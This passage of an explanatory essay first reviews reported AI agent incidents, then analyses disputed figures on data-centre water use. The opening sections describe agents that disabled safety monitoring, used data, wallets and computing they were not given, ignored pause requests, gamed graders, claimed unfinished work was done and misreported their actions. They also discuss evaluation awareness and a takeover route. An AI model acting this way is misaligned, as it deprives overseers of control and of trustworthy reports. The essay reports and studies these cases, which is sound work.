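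There were also small signs of instrumental convergence. Some of the OpenAI agents put their own tasks aside and started gathering access and information that might be useful to the group. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes another agent, ROME, that used computing power set aside for its training to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to. But the OpenAI agents did not act as a single coordinated system. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Their goals stayed steady even though their methods were erratic.

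*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially refused it. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

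A few days later, OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. One had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and took this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor so that a program would match a reference version, then told the user it had not. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The first agent's behaviour is the closest of these cases to the popular version of the paperclip story, because it applied an instruction where nobody meant it to apply.

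It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports only four serious break-ins in a scan of about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training. The two results are compatible because the institute's exercise combined a hacking task, an open internet connection and a model without its usual cyber safeguards, whereas the scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, so a false belief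 may explain some of what looks like indifference to outsiders.

### How training can reward cheating

OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that the training reinforced it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist whom Forlini quotes, explains that this can happen when the scoring program misses a cheat and rewards it, which makes the cheat more likely next time.

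A model is more likely to learn to cheat when it is trained on hard tasks. Suppose that on an easy task, honest work succeeds in 90 attempts out of 100 and undetected cheating in 2. Only about 2% of the rewarded attempts then reinforce cheating. On a hard task, honest work might succeed in 1 attempt and cheating in 4, so 80% of the rewarded attempts reinforce cheating, and on an impossible task all of them do.

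Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes milder versions of the same habit in ordinary use, based mainly on one person's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on unusually hard tasks. The models skipped the difficult parts of a job, said they had finished, and wrote reports that made poor work look good. Redwood calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, rather than to a coherent wrong goal or deliberate sabotage. It sees about a 70% chance that these particular problems will be much smaller within a year, but expects similar ones to persist where work is very hard to check.

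If training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, they may learn to game the grading. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that this could end in an AI takeover.

The incidents are good evidence that models learn to game their grading, but a takeover would require more steps, and none of the incidents comes close to one. Redwood Research sketches one route, with many caveats, in which models come to care about how people will judge their work over longer and longer periods. Such models would have reason to tamper with those judgements, and the surest way for a capable enough model to do so would be to take control from the people who make them.

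### Which lessons hold up

The best-supported lesson of the paperclip story is that a capable system may pursue a measured target well after people wanted it to stop. Recognising a possible ethical problem doesn't reliably prevent this. The agent that took the hospital data and the one that spent the cryptocurrency both questioned in their written reasoning whether they were acting ethically, and both went ahead. This weakens the common objection that a clever machine would realise nobody wanted the paperclips and stop.

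The evidence counts against the picture of a machine that acquires one alien goal early and defends it from then on. In most of these incidents, the agents were trying to pass a test, finish a repair or collect some data, all of which a person had asked them to do. Developers also seem able to change a model's habits between versions. Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 was less prone than Opus 4.5 to leave large tasks unfinished and claim they were finished, though the problem remained. This is weaker evidence, since a machine could become more diligent without changing its goals.

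Tests of newer models are also harder to interpret because the models often recognise them. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice. The figure for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, was 35%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic still rates the risk from the model's misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. The rating may well be right, but it relies partly on tests that the model can often identify.

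Nobody can yet test whether a system would hide a goal until it was strong enough to act on it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In none of them did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is reassuring about those agents, but the catalogue can't include cases that nobody noticed, and OpenAI's October reports show agents starting to interfere with monitoring. Behaviour could also change abruptly as models grow, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment. Bostrom's pi calculator would behave well in every test until it expected to win, and so far researchers have only been able to test systems that people can still switch off.

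## How much water data centres use, and where famous figures went wrong

Water use is much easier to measure than an AI system's goals, yet published figures for data centres differ by factors of ten or even a thousand. A few of these gaps come from mistakes, but more come from differences in what people count.

### Where the water goes

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how data centres remove this heat in two stages. First, air or a liquid carries it away from the servers. This stage can run in a closed loop that recirculates the same liquid and consumes no water. The heat then has to leave the building, and this second stage consumes most of the water.

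In a cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates and takes heat with it. Evaporating a litre removes roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a building that shed all its heat this way would lose about a litre and a half of water for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it used. The minerals stay behind and build up, so operators regularly drain some of the remaining water and top up the system.

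The alternative is to blow outside air over dry coils, as in a car radiator. This uses no water but takes more electricity. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures suggesting that water-cooled data centres can use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. Many buildings use both methods and evaporate water only in hot weather. A company that advertises a "closed-loop" system may be describing only the first stage.

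These choices make a large difference. Among the 12 large operators Han and colleagues compared, on-site water consumption in 2024 ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers used. The same computing job could evaporate more than 20 times as much water at one company as at another.

### One building, several answers

Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, collected figures for 65 facilities around the world, most of them probably large. Average withdrawals ranged from 270 to 3.9 million US gallons a day. (A US gallon is about 3.8 litres.) The median was 121,000 gallons, but a few enormous sites raised the mean to 436,000, so the figure for "a typical data centre" depends heavily on which of the two is used.

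At the median facility that reported both figures, 74% of the water withdrawn did not return to its source. Cooley and Shimabuku also cite studies that put indirect consumption, mainly at power stations, at 2.4 to 12 times direct consumption. Applied to a building that withdraws 121,000 gallons a day, those ratios give the following figures:

| What the figure includes | Gallons a day |
|---|---|
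| Withdrawal on site | 121,000 |
| Consumption on site | about 90,000 |
| Consumption on site and elsewhere, lowest ratio | about 305,000 |
| Consumption on site and elsewhere, highest ratio | about 1,160,000 |

If a developer quotes the second row and a campaigner quotes the last, their figures will differ by a factor of 13, although neither has made a mistake.

Whether withdrawal or consumption is the right figure depends on who is asking. The local water company has to treat and pump every gallon a building withdraws, including what comes back as wastewater. People downstream care more about consumption, which is the water that doesn't come back. According to Han and colleagues, data centres evaporate about 75% of what they withdraw, while other customers of public water systems consume an average of 12%. Most of the water from a shower, for example, goes down the drain and back to a river.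 If water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level, Han and colleagues project that in 2030 American data centres will account for 0.6 to 1.1% of public systems' withdrawals, but 4 to 7% of the water their customers consume.

Counting only direct use can also make water use that has moved elsewhere look like a saving. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (Haider, 2026) modelled data centres in Michigan and found that air cooling halved their total water consumption compared with evaporative cooling, but raised indirect consumption by a third because the buildings needed more electricity. If the air-cooled version uses no water on site, these results imply that for every 100 gallons the evaporative version consumes, about 62 evaporate at the data centre and 38 at power stations. Switching to air cooling would eliminate the use at the data centre but raise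 the use at power stations to about 50 gallons. The town that hosts the data centre would no longer lose water to cooling it, but people near a power station would have more water taken from their river.

The source of the water matters too, but the industry's standard measure of water efficiency counts a litre of treated sewage the same as a litre of drinking water. About three-quarters of the water withdrawn by the 65 facilities Cooley and Shimabuku studied was of drinking quality. The rest included recycled water and seawater. In *An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater*, which Amazon's cloud business funded, Koomey confirmed that 24 Amazon sites were cooling with treated wastewater by the end of 2025. He argues that this does much less environmental harm.

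### The national totals

American data centres directly consume about 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year, according to Water Foundation. The best-known estimate, from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is 17.4 billion gallons in 2023. That is about as much as 580,000 Americans use at home, according to EPRI, an electricity research institute. The laboratory estimated that generating the data centres' electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons. Together, the two amounts are less than 1% of American water consumption, according to ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026). Both figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that stream films and process card payments, so AI accounts for only part of the total.

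These figures may already be too low, because the laboratory's estimate is for a year before most of the AI building boom. Water Foundation puts direct consumption at 60 to 110 billion gallons by 2030. Han and colleagues project the same range if efficiency doesn't improve, and they think large improvements could halve it.

Sources agree fairly well on direct water consumption but hardly agree on indirect consumption. EnergyTech's *Water, More than Power, May Prove Critical Challenge* reports an estimate by the consultancy Bluefield Research of about 54 billion gallons a year, a quarter of the laboratory's figure. Morrison and Moore, in *Data Centers Consume 80-215% More Water When Power Generation Is Included*, estimate that indirect use is roughly one to two times direct use, while the laboratory's estimate is 12 times.

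Hydroelectric dams may explain some of the disagreement. Water evaporates from the lake behind a dam, and some researchers count that loss as water used by whoever uses the electricity. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley objects that this ignores the rain the lake catches, and says that in some studies this evaporation makes up two-thirds of AI's total. Taking two-thirds off the laboratory's combined total would leave about 59 billion gallons of indirect use, close to Bluefield's number, though that may be a coincidence.

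A high ratio of indirect to direct water use can mean that a company uses little water on site. According to the energy news site Latitude Media, Meta is the only one of the four biggest operators to publish its indirect consumption, which in 2024 was more than 20 times its direct consumption. That ratio is high partly because Meta uses unusually little water on site.

The largest figure in circulation comes from *Water Behind the Watts*, which Ceres, a group that promotes sustainable investment, published in August 2026. It estimates that data centres in seven states depend on about 3.4 trillion gallons of fresh water a year for their electricity. That is 16 times the laboratory's figure for the whole country, although the seven states have only about half of its data centres. One year's growth can't explain the gap. Ceres most likely counted withdrawals, which include the huge amounts of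 river water that many power stations take in for cooling and mostly put back. The estimate is also rough, because only 194 of the more than 1,400 power stations reported their water use and Ceres estimated the rest using standard factors.

Two weeks later, Amir (2026) reported in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* that the data centres "consume" 10.4 million acre-feet, more than all the cities in California. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so this is the same amount as Ceres's 3.4 trillion gallons, but readers of the headline would have pictured the water going into the data centres themselves.

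Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who helped write the laboratory's report, objects to counting indirect water use for data centres alone. Hospitals, steelworks and homes with air conditioning also use electricity, but the usual figures for their water use leave out the power station. Including it for data centres and then comparing them with golf courses skews the comparison. Koomey's study *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon's cloud business funded, therefore covers only what happens on site.

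He is right about rankings, but a state deciding whether to approve a data centre still has reason to consider indirect water use. If the new building makes a power station run harder, the river beside that station loses water. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes work by two Harvard researchers who suggest treating cooling water and power-station water as separate problems. This seems better than arguing over whether to add them up, since they usually affect different places and have different solutions. More wind and solar power, for example, would reduce the water used by power stations but not the water used for cooling data centres.

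### A bottle of water per email

The claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water for every email dates from September 2024. That month, the Washington Post reported that GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, used 519 millilitres to write a 100-word email. The Post had worked with researchers at the University of California, Riverside, led by Shaolei Ren, an engineer who studies the environmental costs of computing. An earlier paper from Ren's group, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, had estimated that half a litre would cover roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers from the older GPT-3. People repeating these estimates merged them into "a bottle per prompt".

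In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its chatbot, Gemini, used 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. The Post's figure for an email was 2,000 times as large.

The two figures cover different things. The Riverside researchers counted water used at power stations as well as at the data centre. Google counted only water used at the data centre, a choice that Ren and others criticised. Google included the electricity for cooling and for idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, but left out the water used to make chips and train the model.

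Both sources also gave figures for electricity, however, and these show that the accounting explains very little of the gap. The Post put its email at 140 watt-hours and Google put its median prompt at 0.24:

519 mL / 140 Wh ≈ 3.7 mL per watt-hour

0.26 mL / 0.24 Wh ≈ 1.1 mL per watt-hour

The email used about 3.4 times as much water per unit of electricity as Google's prompt, which is roughly what one would expect from including power stations. It also used nearly 600 times as much electricity. At the Post's rate, Google's prompt would use about 0.9 millilitres of water, less than a quarter of a teaspoon.

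The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much electricity a chatbot needs. The Riverside researchers had to estimate this for a model whose size OpenAI had not published, while Google could measure its own machines. Chatbots had also become more efficient. Google reported a 33-fold improvement for its median prompt in a year, which means the same prompt would have used about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. That is still far below the Post's 140, which was probably much too high even when it was published. More recently, Ren, Han and colleagues have made a stronger argument by studying whether local waterworks can cope, rather than how much water each prompt uses.

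Google's figure is a median for text prompts only, so it doesn't show how much the heaviest requests use. An AI agent that spends hours repairing software may use as much electricity as a very large number of ordinary questions, and no single figure per prompt describes both. The water figure also depends on Google's cooling. The same 0.24 watt-hours would evaporate roughly 0.01 millilitres of water at the operator with the lowest on-site consumption in Han and colleagues' comparison, and roughly 0.33 millilitres at the operator with the highest.

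For an ordinary user, though, the conclusion is safe. Fifty such prompts a day use about three tablespoons of water, including the water used by power stations. If a billion people each sent 50 a day, the data centres themselves would evaporate about 13 million litres a day, compared with the roughly 180 million litres a day that American data centres alone consumed in 2023. These figures don't show how much water a particular data centre will draw from a town's supply. People would need to look that up in the data centre's own records or its permit.

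### The data centre and the town of Cerrillos

Karen Hao's thousandfold error in *Empire of AI* was about a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago. Local water activists read Google's 347-page filing with Chile's environmental agency and found that the company planned to use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents together.

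There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so it takes one line of arithmetic to share the data centre's water out among the residents:

169 × 86,400 / 88,000 ≈ 166 litres per resident per day

Masley says the average Chilean buys about 180 litres of water a day from the municipal supply. The data centre would have used about as much water as the town if it ran at full capacity. The book's claim would be true only if each resident used 0.16 litres a day in total, less than a glass.

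Below Masley's article, Hao and Masley discussed where the figure had come from. Somebody had asked the local water authority, under freedom of information rules, how many litres the residents used, and the authority answered 5,097,946.72 for 2019. Hao thought the number looked odd and asked a Chilean colleague to check the units with the authority, which never replied. Other journalists and organisations who had followed the story vouched for the number, so she used it.

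The authority had answered in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. Masley showed this with a document on the authority's whole network, which supplied about 54 million cubic metres in 2019. Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of that, or 5.4 million cubic metres, so 5.1 million litres could not be right. Hao (2025) confirmed the mistake that December and took full responsibility for it. Correcting the units reduces her ratio from 1,045 to 1.045. The book's corrected sentence is that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

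Masley's main accusation was that the book was wrong by a factor of 4,500. The units account for a factor of 1,000, and the remaining 4.5 comes from his separate complaint that 169 litres a second is a maximum. Companies usually ask for more water than they expect to need, to cover the hottest day with every server running. Masley found that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which had permission to draw about the same amount, used 20% of it. He guessed that the Chilean site would need about a million gallons a day, or a little over a quarter of its maximum.

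He makes an arithmetic error of his own. He correctly converts a million gallons a day into 3.8 million litres a day, but gives the yearly total as 1.767 billion litres, when 3.8 million times 365 is 1.387 billion. Comparing the corrected total with the residents' 5.1 billion litres, as Hao did, gives a ratio of about 0.27, which would make the book's figure too high by a factor of about 3,800.

The exact factor hardly matters, because it combines a thousandfold error that nobody now disputes with one person's estimate, 4.5, of how an unbuilt data centre would have operated. Hao declined to apply any such discount, arguing that there is no agreed figure, that "could use" is accurate for a maximum, and that companies can ask for more water later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon applied to raise the permitted water use of three existing data centres by 48%, citing hotter weather.

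Hao's reply is reasonable up to a point, and The Dalles is only one comparison. But her corrected sentence compares the town's actual annual use with what the data centre would use if it drew its maximum all year. A data centre could use that much, since the highest withdrawal among Cooley and Shimabuku's 65 facilities is almost exactly that amount, but their median facility withdraws about a thirtieth of it. Her sentence would be fairer if it described the data centre's figure as a maximum.

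Hao corrected a second passage at the same time. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027, and the surrounding sentences suggested that this was drinking water for cooling servers. The number came from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, where it measures water withdrawn, including by power stations. The paper's next sentence gives consumption as 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, or about 100 to 158 billion gallons, roughly a tenth as much. Masley calculates that only about 3% of the original figure would be drinking water used in data centres. The book now has "use" instead of "consume" and mentions the power stations.

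Masley overstates his case slightly when he says the other 90% is returned "unaffected". Cooley and Shimabuku note that returned water often differs in quality, and Koomey adds that even a temporary withdrawal can leave less water for others. Still, the correction gives readers a much better idea of the scale, and Masley praised Hao for making it.

### Golf, corn and hamburgers

Even a correct figure in millions of gallons means little to most people, so both sides use comparisons. Masley's best comparison is from Maricopa County, the desert county around Phoenix, Arizona, where developers are building many data centres. The county's data centres were expected to use 905 million gallons in 2025, or 0.12% of its water, while its golf courses use 29 billion gallons. Masley calculates that the data centres also bring in about 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon as the golf courses. Farming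 uses far more water than either. Latitude Media reports that Arizona's alfalfa alone uses 423 billion gallons a year.

These comparisons are good evidence about which water uses to tackle first. A county that wanted to save water would save much more by cutting use on its golf courses and alfalfa fields than by turning away data centres. The comparisons also depend on counting water use consistently. Americans use about 3.2 trillion gallons a year on their lawns, which is more than 180 times what data centres consume directly, but only 14 times as much if the water used to generate their electricity is included.

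Industry representatives often cite a 2024 study from Virginia to argue that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku found that 91% of their 65 facilities withdrew more than the average large office building, and the median withdrew 6.7 times as much. Both claims could be true, because the Virginia study covered only one state and most of the 65 facilities are very large. The second comparison is more relevant to a town that is about to host a very large data centre.

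Comparisons with food can mislead in the opposite direction. The water researchers Mesfin Mekonnen and Arjen Hoekstra estimated in 2012 that a kilogram of beef takes about 15,400 litres of water, or about 2,300 litres for a hamburger. That equals almost nine million Gemini prompts at 0.26 millilitres each. But about 94% of the beef's water is rain that falls on pasture and feed crops, and most of it would have fallen there anyway. If we count only water from rivers, lakes and wells, a burger takes about 80 litres. A prompt takes 0.9 millilitres if we include the water used by power stations, so a burger equals about 90,000 prompts. Skipping a burger still saves far more water than skipping a prompt, but the ratio is about a hundred times smaller than in the popular comparison.

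Rain also complicates Masley's comparison of data centres with corn farming in Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-4. During one month of the training, Microsoft's data centres there used about 11.5 million gallons of water, or 6% of the local district's water. Masley points out that 14 acres of corn, or 4% of an average Iowa corn farm, would need the same amount. But Iowa's corn gets most of its water from rain, which no utility has to treat or pump, so the comparison makes the data centres' demand on the local supply sound smaller than it was.

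Masley responds to this kind of point by arguing that drinking water isn't special, because fresh water is fairly easy to make drinkable and the limit is how much fresh water there is. That is a fair answer for a region planning decades ahead, but it helps less in a town whose treatment plant is already at capacity.

A national share doesn't show this. A data centre in Arizona can't draw on rain in Maine, and an annual average obscures the hot days when data centres need the most water. Even a city-wide share can leave out what people most need to know. Google planned to take two million gallons a day from the drinking-water supply of Montevideo, Uruguay's capital. That was about 1.5% of the city's water, and Masley thinks actual use would have been nearer 0.3%. But the plan became public in 2023, during a drought so severe that salty water was coming out of many residents' taps. Thousands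 of people protested against Google and other industrial water users. Later that year, Google switched to a cooling system that uses no water and cut the site to a third of its planned size.

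## Local peak demand and secrecy: what remains of the water worry

A town can have a full reservoir and still be unable to deliver enough water. The water has to pass through a treatment plant, pumps and pipes, each of which can handle a limited amount per day. Engineers therefore size them for the hottest days of the year, when people water their lawns and many data centres start evaporating water to keep cool. Storage tanks can cover a few hours of high demand, but they help much less in a heatwave that lasts for weeks.

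A user's peaking factor is its highest daily water use divided by its average daily use. Han and colleagues estimate it at 3 to 10 for data centres, and sometimes higher. For a water system's other customers taken together, it is usually between 1.5 and 2.5. One large data centre in West Des Moines, Iowa, uses relatively little water in the cooler months, but its summer peaks made it the waterworks' biggest customer in 2024 and 2025.

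Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has a much higher factor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025), the later phases of the campus would use 702,000 gallons on the busiest day and 8.4 million gallons in a year:

8,400,000 / 365 ≈ 23,000 gallons on an average day

702,000 / 23,000 ≈ 30

Wisconsin is cool enough that the campus should need water for cooling for no more than 480 hours a year. The first phase's use peaks at 234,000 gallons a day but averages under 8,000. The story gave its yearly use as 2.8 million gallons, which twelve days at the peak would use up. One reader complained that the figures didn't add up, because 234,000 gallons every day would come to 85 million a year. The City of Janesville, also in Wisconsin, tells residents in a leaflet that the Mount Pleasant site uses about 8,000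 gallons a day. That is a fair average for the first phase, but the waterworks has to be ready to deliver 29 times as much.

A high peaking factor matters less than the size of the peak in gallons and how much capacity the town has to spare. Microsoft could lower its factor by evaporating water all year, but that would waste water and the town would still need the same pipes. Racine, the city that supplies Mount Pleasant, can probably cope because it already had permission to take seven million gallons a day from Lake Michigan for a Foxconn factory that turned out much smaller than promised.

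Many other towns would find it harder. In a 2006 national survey, American water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity on their busiest day. The Mount Pleasant campus would take most of that. Han and colleagues think the situation is probably no better now.

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten American sites and found that a single data centre's cooling could consume between 0.2% and 134% of what its local utility can deliver on a peak day. Shaolei Ren worked on both papers, so this is not an independent check, but the range shows how little a town can learn from a national average. The 2026 paper also distinguishes a shortage of water from a shortage of capacity. In The Dalles, Oregon, cooling a large data centre would take a negligible share of the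 river even in a drought, yet the city still wants a bigger reservoir.

### New capacity for a few hot days

Han and colleagues estimated how much water capacity the country would have to add by 2030. They took water use per unit of computing from the 2024 reports of 12 large operators and multiplied it by forecasts of computing in 2030. In their fastest-growth case, average use rises by 323 million gallons a day, from 79 million to 402 million. They multiplied this increase by a peaking factor of 4.5, which gives about 1,450 million gallons a day of new capacity.

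| Water per unit of computing | New capacity by 2030 (million gallons a day) | Value of that capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its 2024 level | 697 to 1,451 | $7–58 billion |
| Falls by 5% a year | 431 to 972 | $4–39 billion |
| Falls by 10% a year | 227 to 604 | $2–24 billion |

New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it adds together peaks that would fall on different days in different places. The dollar figures assume that each million gallons a day of capacity costs $10 million to $40 million, a range based on 17 real projects. Some of the capacity already exists, so the figures are not a forecast of new spending.

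The data-centre industry would probably dispute the first row. *DC Mythbuster* (2026), published by the Kansas Department of Commerce, a state agency that promotes business, points out that all Microsoft's new designs since August 2024 evaporate no water for cooling, and that an air-cooled Google site in Texas used only about 10,000 gallons in 2024. If most new buildings follow these examples, water use per unit of computing will fall quickly. But some new buildings don't. Meta describes the data centre it is building in Lebanon, Indiana, as a water-efficient closed-loop design, yet it has reserved eight million gallons a day for the hottest weather.

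The data are also patchy. The 12 operators' reports cover most of the computing done by the big technology companies, but only about 22% of that done by firms that rent out data-centre space, and those firms account for more than half of the projected new capacity. The peaking factor is a judgement based on a handful of sites. Data centres across Northern Virginia have a combined factor of about 3.5, which would cut the top figure in the table from 1,451 to about 1,130. Meta's planned factor in Lebanon is at least 6.3, which would raise the top figure to about 2,030.

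The bottom row's figures of 227 to 604 may be too low even if the efficiency forecast is right. One of the main ways to save water is to evaporate it only on the hottest days, which raises the peaking factor. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they use a factor of 4.5 in all three scenarios. If operators save water this way, yearly use could fall by half while the capacity they need hardly falls.

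These doubts about the peaking factor do not affect the same study's projection that data centres will account for 4 to 7% of the water consumed by customers of public water systems in 2030.

### Three disputes in Newton County

In Newton County, Georgia, the best-known local case, people often treat three separate disputes as one: muddy wells, a shortage of capacity and rising bills.

Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet from a Meta data centre and get their water from a well. Tan's *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* reports that their appliances began to fail within months of construction starting in 2018, and that sediment later blocked their taps. In 2026 the Morrises and three other families sued Meta and others, alleging that tree clearing, blasting and digging sent silt into the groundwater (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse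 its data center of tainting their water*, 2026). Meta denies this, citing a study it commissioned that found groundwater flows away from the families' land.

The timing and the number of households affected support the families' claim, but nobody tested the wells before the work began, so a before-and-after comparison is impossible. Neighbours' accounts also vary: one man told WSB-TV (2026) that his well had become much muddier but he couldn't say Meta was the cause, and another said his well was fine. Neither the state nor the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates private wells, so no regulator is responsible for settling the matter. Even if the families are right, the data centre did not drain their wells to cool its computers. It had not opened when the trouble started, and its water comes from the public supply.

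The county's capacity problem is better documented. By mid-2025, nine companies had applied to build more data centres there, and some asked for as much as six million gallons a day, more than the whole county uses. "We just don't have the water," said Mike Hopkins, who runs the county's water authority. A 2024 report projected that the county would have a water deficit by 2030. This is strong evidence that the county can't promise enough water to new customers, but nobody there had lost water because of those applications.

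Even Meta's share is uncertain. Hopkins put it at 10% of the county's daily use, while WSB-TV reported about 102,000 gallons a day, or 2%. The higher figure might be peak use and the lower one average use, since a peak five times the average would explain the difference, but neither report says so.

Water rates were due to rise by 33% over two years, instead of the usual 2% a year. Masley found that the water authority's documents list Meta's second campus as one reason for its faster spending on infrastructure, alongside inflation and an uncertain housing market. Data centres are therefore part of the reason residents are paying somewhat more, though nobody has worked out how much of the increase is due to them.

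### Has any town lost its water?

In *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use*, Masley claims that there are "no instances anywhere" of a working data centre raising the price of water or leaving local people short of groundwater. The claim about prices is too strong by his own account, because the same article calls Newton County's bills the one example he has found of data centres contributing to a rise. The claim about groundwater is harder to refute. He has challenged the head of More Perfect Union, a media company that campaigns against data centres, to name a place where normal operations restricted people's water, and says he got no example.

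The example of The Dalles supports Masley's argument. Google uses between a quarter and a third of the city's water, which he believes is the highest share anywhere. The city says it would have had to replace its 75-year-old treatment plant with or without Google. It estimates that the work would have raised household bills by 23% without revenue from the data centres, but the actual increase was 7.3%.

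The city's reservoir is more contentious. *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026) linked Google's growth to the city's attempt to enlarge a reservoir in a national forest. City officials and Google deny any connection. Avery notes that the city's 2024 water plan sets aside at least a million gallons a day for an unnamed "large industrial user". However, the city already had a plan in 2006 to raise the dam, though it did nothing about it for the next 14 years, according to OPB (2026), the broadcaster that published Ehrlich's story. The dispute is about future supply and a forest, and no household has gone without water.

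The nearest thing to a counterexample is in Fayetteville, Georgia. *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026) reports that people in one neighbourhood noticed unusually low water pressure in 2025. The county investigated and found that a data-centre developer, QTS, had used more than 29 million gallons through two unbilled connections. The county's water director thought this probably took about four months, which would be roughly 240,000 gallons a day, far above the peak agreed when the project was planned. QTS paid the $147,474 it owed and said it had used the water for construction work such as mixing concrete and controlling dust. The article implies that QTS's water use caused the low pressure, but the county has not shown that it did.

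Masley sets construction cases aside because any large building could cause the same trouble. He is right that they are not evidence of how much water using AI consumes. He also accepts that Meta wronged the Newton County families, though Meta does not. But a council deciding whether to approve a data centre has to consider the years of construction as well as the centre's operation. In Fayetteville, construction will continue for another three to five years.

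The lack of harm to residents is also weak evidence that water utilities had nothing to worry about, because they have often protected residents by refusing data centres the capacity they asked for or making them wait. Newton County could not supply the six million gallons a day. Meta's building in Lebanon may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when new water supplies are due. Masley cites Loudoun County, Virginia, as a place with a great many data centres and no harm to residents, but many of those data centres use air cooling. Han and colleagues calculate that if all the county's data centres had evaporated water for cooling, they could have used up the local utility's spare capacity on the hottest days.

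Botetourt County, Virginia, may be a harder test. Google plans a campus there that would use up to two million gallons of water a day at first and might later need eight million. The county's agreement with the water utility states that the expansion "will limit the water supply available" to other places and hold back their development. The sources disagree about who will pay for new supplies. Han and colleagues cite an expectation that Google will pay roughly $300 million, whereas *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure* (Willson, 2026) reports that the county will contribute up to that amount and expects to recover it from Google's taxes.

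### What residents are allowed to know

Residents can't judge any of this without the figures, and they have often had to fight for them. In September 2021 the Oregonian newspaper asked The Dalles how much water it had supplied to Google the year before. The city refused to say, arguing that the number was a trade secret. When the local district attorney ordered the city to release it, the city sued the newspaper, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *City of The Dalles v. Rogoway*. Fortune (2026) reports that Google funded the lawsuit. Google was planning another data centre in the city at the time, and Parks (2021), in *Residents seek more transparency from Google in water deal with The Dalles*, found that Google had forbidden officials to disclose how much water the new centre would use.

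Google said it objected because competitors could learn how it cools its servers. It dropped the objection after 13 months, and the city then gave up the case, its mayor told the Oregonian (carried by KNKX, 2022). The city agreed to release ten years of figures, publish Google's annual water use in future and pay $53,000 in legal costs. The records showed that Google used 355 million gallons in 2021, about a quarter of the city's total.

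The newspaper won only annual totals, however. An annual total of 355 million gallons averages just under a million gallons a day. The part of the network that supplies Google has a peaking factor of 2.2, so Google probably took more than two million gallons on the hottest day. People outside the city and the company still have to estimate the peak-day figure.

The Mount Pleasant figures came out in a similar way. An environmental group asked Racine for them, waited 210 days, and got them two days after another group sued. The city said it had no nondisclosure agreement with Microsoft, though such agreements are common in these deals. It had delayed because Microsoft had asked it to treat some documents as trade secrets. Microsoft later dropped the request, as Google had. Both companies gave up their claims under pressure without obvious harm to their businesses, so it is hard to believe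 that secrecy was essential.

Wisconsin has no legal process for telling the public about a very large new water user, according to The Daily Reporter (2026). The environmental group Clean Wisconsin wants companies to disclose how much water they will need on the hottest, driest days. Han and colleagues recommend that operators report peak withdrawal, consumption and discharge for each site, since most now publish only annual totals, often for the whole company.

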